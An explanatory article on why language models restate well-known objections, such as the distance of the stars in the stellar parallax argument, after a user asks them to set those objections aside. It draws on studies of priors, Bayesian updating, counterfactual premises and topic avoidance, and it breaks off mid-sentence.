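# Training-data priors and failed induction in language models: why models restate consensus rebuttals they were told to set aside

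## What induction, priors and consensus rebuttals are

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People use them to draw conclusions from evidence, and sometimes a person wants the conclusion that the evidence alone supports, without the well-known objection to it. The model may answer with the objection anyway. An old argument in astronomy illustrates this.

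### The missing parallax

If the Earth travels round the Sun, an observer in January is about 300 million kilometres from where they will be in July. The stars, or at least the nearer ones, should therefore seem to shift a little over the year. Astronomers call this annual parallax, and nobody saw it before the telescope. The best observer of that time was the Danish nobleman Tycho Brahe (1546–1601). Graney (2011), in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the Absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, reports that Tycho could fix a star's position to within an arcminute, which is a sixtieth of a degree, or about a thirtieth of the Moon's apparent width.

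In 1651 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli included the absence of stellar parallax among 77 arguments against a moving Earth. According to the argument, the Earth's motion ought to change the height of the stars noticeably over six months, but astronomers had found no change. An Earth at rest would produce no parallax, so its defenders had nothing to explain. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (Graney, 2011) summarises Riccioli's 77 arguments in English.

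Copernicus himself raised the objection to this argument when he published his heliocentric theory in 1543, writing that the stars are so far away that the effect of the Earth's motion vanishes. Tycho thought the distances this required were absurd. Graney calculates that for the shift to stay below Tycho's limit of one arcminute, the stars had to be almost 7,000 times as far away as the Sun, with a gap beyond Saturn more than 700 times Saturn's own distance from the Sun.

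Copernicus was right, and in 1838 the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel announced a parallax of 0.314 arcseconds for the star 61 Cygni. Reid and Menten (2020), in *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited*, reworked his data, about a hundred measurements against each of two fainter stars, and got nearly the same figure. The modern value is 0.286. Parallax is half of the star's full shift over six months, and an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute, so the full shift is roughly a hundredth of the one-arcminute limit of Tycho's measurements.

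The standard objection today is therefore that the stars are too distant for the naked eye to detect the shift, and that Bessel measured it in 1838. This objection tends to accompany the old argument. For example, UNLV's teaching page *aristotle stellar parallax* grants that the argument was strong for its time, but in the next sentence calls it "of course, a WRONG argument" and soon afterwards mentions the distance of the stars and Bessel's result.

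Now suppose that a user gives a model only the old observations: careful observers compared the positions of stars half a year apart and found no shift as large as their instruments could detect. The user tells the model to leave out the point about distance, and the later measurement too, and asks what general claim about the Earth the observations support. The model might reply in any of these ways (the wording is illustrative):

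- "The observations favour an Earth at rest. A moving Earth should make at least the nearer stars shift over half a year, and nobody found a shift."
- "The observations favour an Earth at rest. However, we now know that the stars are too far away for the naked eye to see the shift, which Bessel measured in 1838."
- "These observations do not show that the Earth is at rest. The stars are so far away that the shift is invisible without a good telescope, and Bessel measured it in 1838."

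The user asked for an inference and told the model not to raise an objection. A reply that gives only the inference follows both instructions. A reply that gives the inference and then adds the objection breaks the second instruction, but this failure is mild because the user can delete the last sentence and keep the rest. A reply that gives only the objection breaks the same instruction and also omits the inference.

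A model does not fail by expressing ordinary caution. It may add that the observations favour a resting Earth without proving it, or that better instruments could change the conclusion, because neither remark brings in the distance of the stars. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) collects outputs that closely resemble the two kinds of failing reply, in which models told only to report a document's claim added a correction or reported the opposite claim.

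### How a repeated claim becomes a likely answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large number of values set during training.

The first training stage is pretraining. The training procedure runs the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. This lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. According to *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), models absorb general and specialist knowledge implicitly from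 the text.

Suppose 100 passages in the training text mention the missing parallax. Of these, 90 go on to discuss the distance of the stars, and 10 leave the old argument unanswered. If the model cannot tell the passages apart beforehand, its average penalty is lowest when it gives a continuation about distance a probability of 0.9. Training therefore makes the model likely to produce objections that people often repeat.

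Real training text is far messier, but researchers can deliberately vary the repetition. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that further trained existing models on sentences about people, forty per person. The sentences paired a cue with two competing answers, and the experiment tested five levels of imbalance between them. The more uneven the pairing, the more the models later favoured the answer that had appeared more often with the cue. This held for all nine combinations of model and random seed. The result is evidence about added training, and the paper does not claim to reconstruct the models' original pretraining data.

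Frequency may not be the only influence on which answer a model prefers. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes training text in which every problem occurs exactly twice, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would prefer the correct answer half the time. The smaller models, with 3.5 to 26 million parameters, did no better than chance. At 86 million parameters, models preferred the correct answer 59.0% of the time when the errors were random. These models are tiny by current standards and the effect is modest, but it suggests that training can favour a correct answer even when it is no more frequent than a wrong one. In the parallax case, both influences would favour the objection, since it is common and correct.

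After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions, because the web contains such lists. Post-training is the later stage that turns the model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from people who rate answers, a method that *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes as inferring people's preferences from their feedback. Much of a model's tendency to follow an instruction such as "leave this out" comes from post-training.

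### Induction and deduction

Induction is the step from particular pieces of evidence to a general claim or rule. Its conclusions are never certain, and more than one may fit the same evidence. Chen and colleagues give the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, and so on, for which both (−1)<sup>n</sup> and cos(*n*π) are correct rules. A rule that breaks the pattern at the thousandth term would also fit the numbers shown.

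Deduction carries a guarantee that induction lacks: if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. All swans are white, this bird is a swan, so this bird is white. (Mathematical induction, despite its name, is a method of deductive proof.)

The parallax argument contains both deductive and inductive steps. The deductive step is geometric. If the Earth orbits the Sun and the stars lie closer than about 7,000 times the Sun's distance, the stars must shift by more than an arcminute. Observers found no such shift. It follows with certainty that either the Earth is at rest or the stars are farther away than that, but deduction cannot establish which.

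Concluding from the observations that the Earth is at rest takes induction. A resting Earth would produce them however far away the stars were, but a moving Earth would produce them only if the stars were enormously far away. The observations are therefore evidence for a resting Earth. The Earth does move, but good induction from limited evidence can lead to a false conclusion.

Telling the model to set aside the claim that the stars are distant does not require it to assume that they are near. Setting a claim aside means reasoning without it, which differs from denying it or forgetting it. Distance is one of the two possibilities that the geometry leaves open, but excluding it from the reasoning does not settle the question in favor of the other. The user asks which conclusion the observations favor, and the answer does not depend on whether anybody has settled how far away the stars are.

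He and Chen follow the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who called forming a hypothesis "abduction" and testing it against further observations "induction". Under these definitions, the parallax question would fall partly under each. Chen and colleagues use "induction" more broadly, to cover all the reasoning from the observations to the claim about the Earth.

### Evidence, prior and rebuttal

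In the example, the evidence is the comparisons of star positions and their null result, which the user puts into the prompt. The prior is the probability that training has led the model to assign to a claim before that evidence is added. The model would not necessarily state this prior if asked.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers a version that one can count. Take a topic *k* and something that texts do with it, *t*. The prior for *t* given *k* is

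π(*t* | *k*) = *c*(*k*, *t*) / *C*(*k*),

where *c*(*k*, *t*) is the number of times that *t* occurs with *k* in the training text and *C*(*k*) is the total for everything that occurs with *k*. In the toy case above, with the missing parallax as *k* and the distance of the stars as *t*, this gives 90/100. The paper uses such counts as stand-ins for the probabilities inside a model, which nobody can read off directly from a corpus. Its main interest is the conflict in which the counts favour one answer and the evidence in the prompt favours another. Who wins that conflict depends on the strength of each, and Bayes' theorem gives the arithmetic.

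A consensus rebuttal is a widely endorsed objection to a claim, repeated often in the training text. "The stars are too distant, and Bessel measured the shift in 1838" is the consensus rebuttal to the argument from missing parallax. A restatement is a model's assertion of such a rebuttal after the user has said to set it aside. Both failing replies to the parallax question contain a restatement, and in one of them it replaces the induction entirely.

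### A correct statement can be the wrong answer

Consensus is a matter of how many people, or texts, agree. In Tycho's day the consensus was that the Earth did not move, and Graney puts the number of identifiable Copernicans at perhaps fifteen. Present consensus is right about the Earth, but its short form simplifies the history. Wilhelm von Struve had announced a tentative parallax for the star Vega in 1837, and Thomas Henderson had made the observations for his parallax of Alpha Centauri in 1832 and 1833, so historians still discuss who deserves the credit, as Reid and Menten note. Astronomers had also accepted that the Earth moves before Bessel's work. Graney (2012), in *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo*, points to James Bradley's detection in 1728 of stellar aberration, an effect of the Earth's motion on starlight.

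Language models can also confuse what is true with what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests this by giving models examples that are obviously true or false ("The Renaissance began in Japan") and then asking about surprising truths (a day on Mercury is longer than its year) and common misconceptions. Performance swung back and forth during pretraining instead of steadily improving.

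The truth of the rebuttal is irrelevant to the parallax question, though. People made the same mistake with Tycho long before language models existed. He had also argued that stars at Copernican distances would have to be enormous, since they seem to have a width to the naked eye. The French astronomer Delambre replied that no star has an apparent diameter of even one arcsecond. An encyclopedia article of 1836, which Graney reprints, answers: "Undoubtedly, but what would you have answered then". Only the telescope could reveal that the width is an illusion, and Tycho died before it existed.

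Delambre's fact was correct, but it had no bearing on how well Tycho reasoned. A reply that offers only the rebuttal has the same problem. It addresses whether the Earth is at rest, when the user asked what a particular set of observations supports. Its sentences about the stars can all be accurate, so a test that scores only accuracy can easily miss this failure.

There seems to be no controlled study of this exact behaviour across several models, so the evidence comes from studies of its parts and bears on two possible explanations. One is a shared prior, meaning that models trained on much the same text all give the rebuttal such a high probability that neither the evidence they are given nor the instruction to set it aside displaces it. The other is a capability gap, meaning that reasoning without a familiar claim is hard, and the models that restate the rebuttal are the ones less able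 to do it.

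## How a strong prior outweighs the evidence given

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1:10 for a claim mean that the claim is a tenth as probable as its negation, so its probability is 1/11, or about 9%. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves the odds from 1:10 to 3:10.

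Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log(new odds) = log(starting odds) + sum of log(likelihood ratios).

A user who tells a model to set a rebuttal aside wants this sum without the rebuttal in it. The model may manage that only in part. Suppose the rebuttal, at full strength, would divide the odds of the claim by a factor *R*, and that a share λ (lambda) of its effect survives the instruction. Then

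log(new odds) = log(starting odds) − λ·log(*R*) + sum of log(likelihood ratios).

The middle term stands for leakage, the influence of a set-aside claim on the answer, even if the answer doesn't mention it. At λ = 0 the model has set the rebuttal aside completely, and at λ = 1 the instruction has had no effect. The formula is an illustration, not a published fit, and the numbers below are invented.

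### The parallax example in numbers

Suppose the claim is that the Earth is at rest. Its odds start at 1:10, the rebuttal would divide them by 1,000, and each independent observation of a star that doesn't shift multiplies them by 3.

| Share that leaks (λ) | Odds before the observations | Odds after three observations | Observations needed to pass even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:10 | 2.7:1 | 3 |
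| 0.5 | 1:316 | 1:12 | 6 |
| 1 | 1:10,000 | 1:370 | 9 |

Each observation triples the odds. With no leakage, the odds must rise by a factor of 10 to reach even, which takes three observations, because two give a factor of 9 and three give 27. If half of the rebuttal leaks, the starting odds fall by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so the required factor rises to about 316. Five observations give 243 and six give 729, so six are needed. At full leakage the required factor is 10,000, which takes nine observations, because eight give 6,561 and nine give 19,683.

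A user who supplies three observations would therefore get "the Earth is at rest" from a model with no leakage and "the Earth moves" from a model with full leakage, even though both models gave the observations the same weight. A low enough prior can cause the failure even when the model updates correctly on the evidence.

The cause is also hard to identify from a model's answers. By the same arithmetic, a model with starting odds of 1:10,000 and no leakage gives the same answers, for any number of observations, as one with starting odds of 1:10 and full leakage. The first model follows the instruction but has a low prior for the claim, while the second ignores the instruction. Telling them apart requires at least comparing answers with and without the instruction.

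The formula simplifies the astronomy in two ways. First, it treats the observations as independent, but if the stars are very far away, none of them will visibly shift, so the tenth null result adds much less evidence than the first. Second, it treats the rebuttal as a fixed penalty, which suits Bessel's measurement because that is direct evidence against a resting Earth, but doesn't suit the distance of the stars. If the stars are far enough away, a moving Earth produces no visible shift either, so the likelihood ratio for each observation is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If that half of the rebuttal leaks completely, no number of naked-eye observations will bring the odds to even.

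*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published match to the formula, a fit by Bigelow and colleagues to language models' answers. In that fit, steering a model (editing its internal activations as it runs) adds a constant to the log-odds, much as the leakage term does. Each further example shifts the log-odds less than the one before. If the same held for the parallax question, the model would need more observations than the table shows.

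### Following examples that contradict the prior

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. A prominent explanation is that the model performs approximate Bayesian inference, using the examples to update an implicit prior over possible tasks. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) tested this with flips of a biased coin. It concludes that models update in a roughly Bayesian way in simple cases, and that their weaker performance in complex cases may come from poor priors rather than failed updating.

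On that account, a model that restates the rebuttal resembles the bottom row of the table, where the updating is sound but the prior is too strong for the evidence to overcome. But there is no widely repeated objection about a particular coin, so researchers have looked for stronger priors with flipped-label experiments. They give a model examples with the labels swapped and check whether it follows the swapped labels.

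One of these experiments is close to the parallax case because it asked for general rules. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, had GPT-4o and two other models write hypotheses in plain language that separate one class of items from another. There were five tasks:

- unhealthy online comments
- funny Reddit posts
- genuine hotel reviews as opposed to invented ones
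- pneumonia on chest X-rays
- questions about images that lead a model to report objects that are not there

The researchers then used each hypothesis to classify new items. The best of GPT-4o's five hypotheses reached an average accuracy of 68.56% with 30 labelled examples in the prompt and 68.62% with none. Two methods that refined the hypotheses over several rounds also did no better with examples than without.

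Swapping the labels also had little effect. On most tasks accuracy stayed within 3 points of the score without examples, and the largest drop was about 4.5 points, on hotel reviews. Averaged over the five tasks, accuracy fell from 68.56% with correct labels to 65.15% with swapped ones. With a different example layout, it fell only from 67.88% to 67.49%. Because the scoring used the true labels, a model that had generalised from the swapped ones should have scored well below 50%.

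In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues gave the model six examples presented as positive sentiment, up to five of which were actually negative, and asked for a hypothesis and the examples that supported it. When five were negative, the model cited about one positive example on average. It kept the ordinary meaning of "positive" and left out the examples that did not fit.

The prior seems to override the evidence here, but that is not obviously wrong, because the prompt named the task. A person who is asked to describe unhealthy comments and receives polite ones may well suspect that somebody mixed up the labels. By Bayes' theorem, this suspicion is justified if a mix-up is more probable than polite comments being unhealthy. The parallax user said outright which objection to leave out, so the model has less reason to suspect a mistake in that case.

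Later results differ. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) swapped answer options such as "hate" and "non-hate" and counted the swapped answer as correct. On tasks it classes as contextual knowledge understanding, all the models learned the new labels, and those that use self-attention, the standard design, gained most from additional examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found less flexibility in small models. On two sets of film reviews, they gave the swapped label 51.6% and 52.6% of the time, which is about chance, so the examples had weakened the models' preference for the old labels but had not taught them the new ones. The paper also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this means little because the measure counts only predictions that match both the true label and its opposite, which no prediction can do.

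The three studies used different models and tasks, and a model's choice of label may be easier to shift than the rule it writes. The log-odds formula can fit any of their results if one chooses the prior afterwards. Testing the formula would require measuring the prior first and then predicting how many examples would reverse the answer.

### Premises that contradict stored knowledge

Stating a premise openly removes the suspicion of mislabelling. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) told models to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about cause and effect, on which guessing would score 50%. They tested GPT-4o, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-5 in its thinking mode. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 160 worked examples.

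| The premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats stored knowledge | Rain causes flooding. Does rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75%; about 90% after fine-tuning |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Rain makes deserts expand. Does rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50%; slightly better after fine-tuning |
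| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does rain lead to flooding? | High; near perfect for GPT-5 |

Accuracy fell most when the premise contradicted a stored fact, and the answers shifted between the fact and the premise. This is good evidence that stored knowledge interferes with reasoning from a stated assumption, and GPT-5's reasoning did not prevent it. Conflict explains only part of the loss, because accuracy had already dropped to between 60% and 75% when the premise was just unfamiliar. Some of the difficulty therefore lay in combining a new premise with old knowledge. The questions are also debatable, since a model could accept that rain makes deserts expand and still doubt that it helps cacti.

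Models can also make the opposite error and rely on the prompt when it doesn't bear on the question. Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a network of invented facts, then fine-tuned them on counterfactual questions. The models soon learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned, and they never did well on questions where the premise was irrelevant.

The study resembles the parallax case but tests a different skill. Its models had to reason from a claim they had learned was false, while the parallax user asks the model only to leave out a true claim. A model could be good at one and bad at the other.

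### Hypotheses the model does not consider

In the flipped-label and counterfactual experiments, the model already prefers one answer. The number game shows how induction can also fail because the right hypothesis is never considered.

A computer program has produced the numbers 2, 16 and 4. Will it also produce 12? The numbers fit "even numbers" and "powers of 2", but it would be a suspicious coincidence for a program that picks even numbers at random to choose only powers of 2. Bayes' theorem expresses this through the size principle. If a rule *h* covers |*h*| numbers and the program picks among them at random, the probability of a particular sequence of *n* examples is

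*p*(examples | *h*) = 1/|*h*|<sup>*n*</sup>.

From 1 to 100 there are 50 even numbers and 7 powers of 2. After one example, the likelihood ratio in favour of powers of 2 is 50/7, or about 7. After three examples, it is (50/7)³, or about 364. People also come to prefer the narrower rule as they see more examples.

In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) gave the game to five models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o, using 146 sets of numbers. They compared the models' answers with human judgments from an earlier study. They also made a version with 181 sets of cities, where Austin, Dallas and Houston suggest "cities in Texas" more strongly than "cities in the United States".

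When given only the basic question, the models mostly did not increasingly favour the narrow rule, and tended to answer yes to everything. In the number game, Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people. The researchers then added each number's properties to the prompt, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2. With this information, most models increasingly favoured the narrow rule as examples accumulated, although the effect was uneven. GPT-4o closely matched the human pattern.

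GPT-4o had scored 0.98 out of 1 on a separate test of these properties, so the longer prompt gave it almost no new information. The prompt instead brought the candidate rules into the model's reasoning. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step, with two worked examples, had a similar effect.

The log-odds formula assumes that a model compares the claim with its negation. If the model has not included the claim among the possible conclusions, the size of its prior doesn't matter, and the remedy is to list those conclusions in the prompt. The number game involves no rebuttal, so a model that fails to conclude that the Earth is at rest may also be failing because it never included that conclusion. The study shows that the problem exists, but its models are now old, and current models may have it to a lesser degree.

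### A comparison with exact Bayesian answers

To check whether a model updates correctly, we need to know the correct answer at each step. For most questions we don't, because nobody can list every hypothesis. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, used a setting small enough to list them all. They defined a programming language with five instructions that act on a row of bits, and enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. Shorter programs have higher prior probabilities. In the induction test, a model receives up to eight input-output pairs from one hidden program and predicts the output for another input. Bayes' theorem gives the exact probabilities for comparison.

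The study covers 105 runs, from small open models to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The best answered 92% of the questions correctly when given all eight examples. But as examples were added, runs often got questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. In the 98 complete runs, adding an example changed a wrong answer to a right one 13,702 times and a right answer to a wrong one 6,545 times. Runs ended with a wrong answer on 24% of the tasks they had solved at some point.

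A prior could explain this even though every example was true, because even a perfect Bayesian can lose a right answer as it sees more evidence. Suppose three rules remain. A, the true rule, has probability 0.3, B has 0.3 and C has 0.4. For the question at hand, A and B predict 1 and C predicts 0, so the best answer is 1, which has probability 0.6 and is right. The next example rules out B. This raises the probability of A to 0.43 and that of C to 0.57, so the best answer becomes 0, which is wrong. Another example rules out C, which raises the probability of A to 1 and makes the answer right again.

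The exact Bayesian reference also lost right answers. It lost 46 and gained 406, always at the first or second example, and recovered every loss by the end. Relative to their gains, the language models lost right answers about four times as often, and many of the losses were permanent. A different prior could keep a wrong rule in contention for longer, and nobody told the models which prior the reference used, so Ozelim and Zenil present the reversals as a finding about behaviour and do not claim to rule out every prior. Some reversals may be noise, because Claude Fable 5 repeated its answers only 86% of the time when the researchers sent it the same prompts twice.

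The content of the errors is harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating. In the runs where the researchers recorded individual answers, 41% of the wrong ones exactly copied an output the model had already seen in an example, and by the eighth example 70% did. A reasoner eliminating rules would have less and less reason to copy as the examples accumulated. The models also remained too uncertain. After eight examples, they gave the right answer a probability of 0.58 among the candidates still possible, while the reference gave it 0.999.

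These results are for quick answers. The researchers had to switch off or minimise step-by-step reasoning in the leading commercial models to obtain probabilities from them.

### What "prior" can mean

In the log-odds formula the prior is a single number, and an observation has the same weight however the user words it. Models do not treat evidence this consistently, as Li and colleagues showed with a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses gives the next head a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That probability is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and after twenty in forty, but a few new tosses will move the first estimate much further than the second. The researchers could therefore add new tosses and use the change in the model's estimate to work out how many observations its earlier belief was equivalent to.

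An ideal observer would count 64 coin tosses as 64 tosses' worth of evidence. Nine open models weighted them as if there were between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed each toss, and between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question also affected whether models followed an instruction to assume a particular probability of heads. Of the six models given this instruction, none departed from it when asked how many heads to expect in a hundred tosses, but four did when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss.

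Reasoning made a large difference. When three of the models wrote down the counts before answering, they gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they saw the full list or only the totals. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came near 64 in both formats, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the full list.

Coin flips are very different from claims about the Earth's motion, but these results limit what "prior" can mean. An experimenter can use the word for the measured probability that a model assigns to a claim, in a given wording, before it has any evidence, but not for a fixed quantity inside the model that trades off against evidence at a constant rate. Similarly, λ can't be treated as fixed, because how strongly an instruction affects the model can depend on the question that follows it.

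It is also circular to infer a strong prior from the restatement and then use that prior to explain the restatement. To test for a strong prior, an experimenter should first ask about the Earth with no observations in the prompt, then add them a few at a time, with and without the instruction to set the rebuttal aside. If the answers move steadily towards a resting Earth but start too far from it, a strong prior is a reasonable explanation. If they do not move at all, the model may still be using the distance of the stars to explain away the observations, or it may not be considering a resting Earth as a possible conclusion. If they move back and forth, the model is not weighing the evidence as the formula describes, and changing the prior in the formula will not fix that.

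## What it takes to set a claim aside

A user who tells a model to leave out the distance of the stars may want any of four things. The model could be meant:

- not to mention the claim
- not to use it in its reasoning
- to suppose that it is false
- to answer as someone who never learned it would

The parallax user wants the first two, but a model could easily take the instruction in one of the other ways. A reply can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. The replies below are illustrative.

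| Reply | Succeeds at | Fails at |
|---|---|---|
| "The observations favour neither view." | Not mentioning the claim | Not using it: without it, a missing shift does favour an Earth at rest |
| "Leaving aside how far away the stars are, the observations favour an Earth at rest." | Not using the claim | Not mentioning it |
| "The observations prove that the Earth is at rest." | Supposing the claim false | Not going beyond the evidence: the proof works only if the stars are near |
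| "The observations favour an Earth at rest, unless the stars are much farther away than anyone thinks." | Answering as someone who never learned the claim | Not mentioning it |

The last reply may look like cheating, but someone who had never learned the claim could still think of it, as Copernicus did.

A request to suppose the rebuttal false is also ambiguous. The user might mean that Bessel looked for a shift in a star's position and found none, which would be strong new evidence for a stationary Earth, or that he never looked, which would leave the evidence unchanged.

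Readers can easily see whether a reply mentions the distance of the stars. It is harder to tell whether the model used that claim without mentioning it, because a reply that "the observations favour neither view" could result from such use or just from excessive caution.

### The problem of old evidence

Reasoning without a claim, or answering as if one had never learned it, is difficult even in principle. Philosophers of science met the difficulty in a different form, which they call the problem of old evidence. The American philosopher Clark Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, raised it against the view that evidence *e* supports a theory *T* when learning *e* makes *T* more probable. By Bayes' theorem,

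P(*T* | *e*) = P(*T*) × P(*e* | *T*) / P(*e*).

If scientists already know *e*, then P(*e*) is 1 and so is P(*e* | *T*). The right-hand side reduces to P(*T*), so the evidence gives the theory no support. Yet in 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and other physicists found the argument very forceful. Astronomers had established the anomaly more than half a century earlier. Allowing for some doubt about *e* hardly helps. If P(*e*) is 0.99 and the theory implies *e*, a theory with a probability of 0.3 rises only to 0.303.

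In the parallax example, a model trained on astronomy has this problem with both the observations and the rebuttal, because its training text contains both. The probability it gives to a resting Earth may already reflect the missing shift, in which case reading about the shift again in the prompt should change nothing. Bayes' theorem cannot remove either the observations or the rebuttal, because a claim with a probability of 1 keeps that probability whatever one learns next. To work out what the observations would support without the rebuttal, one needs the probabilities the model would have had if its training text had never included the rebuttal. Somebody has to supply these, as with the starting odds of 1:10 in the log-odds example.

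### The beliefs one would have had

The natural solution is to use counterfactual degrees of belief, which are the probabilities a person would have assigned without knowing the evidence. The philosopher Colin Howson was its main defender. *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (Eva and Hartmann, 2019) describes his proposal as imagining our background knowledge without the evidence, then asking how much learning the evidence would raise our belief in the theory.

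This works for coins. Suppose that three tosses give two heads and a tail. Before the tosses, a fair coin had a 3/8 chance of producing that result, and that is the number to use even though we now know the result. Glymour doubted that scientific cases offer any such number. Le Verrier calculated Mercury's anomaly in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890. Both used an approximation that left open whether the whole anomaly was a mathematical error. In 1912 Doolittle obtained nearly the same value as Newcomb by a different method. Confidence in the anomaly grew over decades, so there is no single earlier time from which to take the probability.

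It is also unclear how much else to remove. Someone who doesn't know that the stars are distant might be Tycho or a modern reader with one gap in their knowledge. The modern reader still knows that light from the nearest stars takes years to arrive, and could quickly work out the missing claim from that. If we remove that fact too, we still have to decide where to stop. Glymour makes the same point about physicists. If they must imagine themselves in an earlier period, they need to know which one, and they would have to study a lot of history before they could judge a theory.

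Eva and Hartmann quote a further objection from the philosopher Ellery Eells, that without the evidence, people might never have thought of the theory. In some cases, knowing the evidence may even have saved the person's life, so without it they would be dead and have no beliefs. The second case is far-fetched, but it shows that asking what someone would have believed means considering a whole alternative history, when the scientist wanted to know only how the evidence bears on the theory.

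Howson eventually gave up the counterfactual answer. In *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson, 2017) he treats probability as the plausibility of one statement given another, regardless of what anyone believes. To set a fact aside, one leaves it out of the "given" part. This removes the need for an alternative history, but it still requires starting plausibilities, and Howson notes that purely logical criteria fail to fix them even in very simple formal languages. He thinks a rough ranking of the hypotheses is often enough. According to Eva and Hartmann, philosophers still have little consensus on how to solve the problem.

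### How much this matters for the parallax question

A calculation shows which part of the user's question remains. Let *r* be the probability that the stars are too distant for the naked eye to detect a shift. Ignoring measurement error, observers will find no shift with probability 1 if the Earth is at rest and with probability *r* if it moves. Finding no shift therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1/*r* in favour of a resting Earth.

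At *r* = 1, the model uses the claim in full and the ratio is 1, so the observations favour neither view. At *r* = 0, the model supposes the claim is false, and the observations rule out a moving Earth. To reason without the claim, the model has to use a value in between, and the ratio depends heavily on which one. It is 2 if *r* is 0.5, and 100 if *r* is 0.01. Tycho would have chosen a low value and Copernicus a high one, and telling the model to leave out the distance of the stars doesn't determine which is right.

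But every value of *r* between 0 and 1 gives a ratio above 1, so the observations always favour a resting Earth, and only the strength of the support varies. A model can therefore say which claim the observations favour without solving the problem of old evidence. If the user instead asks how confident to be, the answer depends on *r* and the starting odds, so an experimenter must specify both before scoring a model's confidence.

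### The requirement to use all the evidence

One might object that nobody should reason this way. Rudolf Carnap, whose *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) did much to make probability the usual framework for studying evidence, held that anyone applying inductive logic to a real situation must take into account all the evidence they have. Without this requirement of total evidence, a person could reach almost any conclusion by choosing which facts to consider.

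Carnap's requirement concerns what to believe. Someone deciding whether the Earth moves must include Bessel's measurement, even if told to ignore it. But one can also use Carnap's logic to calculate how strongly any part of the evidence supports a claim, and a historian judging Tycho's reasoning needs that calculation. A model that restates the rebuttal may be following the requirement when the user wanted only the calculation.

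### Naming the thing to avoid

Not mentioning a claim seems much simpler, since it requires no alternative history. It is difficult in practice because telling someone what to avoid also reminds them of it.

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues asked people to say aloud whatever came into their minds for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell if they did. The participants could not keep the bear out of their thoughts. When they were then asked to think about it, they did so more than people who had been asked to think about it from the start. Psychologists call this ironic rebound. One explanation is that people have to bring a thought to mind to check that they are avoiding it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) applies this explanation to language models. The analogy is loose, because Wegner's rebound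 appeared after the instruction to avoid the thought had ended, while studies of models measure what happens while the instruction is in force.

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), an early study of language models, tested whether they could avoid a topic when told to. The conversations were designed to lead towards the topic, while standing instructions banned it and named an alternative. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities had to avoid American ones. OpenHermes-7B, a small open model, mentioned the banned topic in 33% of replies without the instructions and 36% with them. The rate for OpenHermes-13B was 34% in both cases. The instructions lowered the rate from 33% to 25% for Llama-2-13B-Chat and from 33% to 13% for GPT-4.

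Only one of the four models got worse, by three percentage points, though the paper presents the backfiring as a general tendency. Further training on pairs of replies, one with the banned topic and one revised to remove it, reduced the rates of the two OpenHermes models to 17% and 15%. Much of the failure therefore came from how developers had trained these models, all of which are now obsolete.

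Mann and colleagues tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on about 5,000 prompts built from a template. Each prompt gave a topic, an instruction such as "do not mention sheep", and then up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The filler was related text, grammatical text with little content, or repetition. The researchers then measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token and compared it with the average after the longest fillers:

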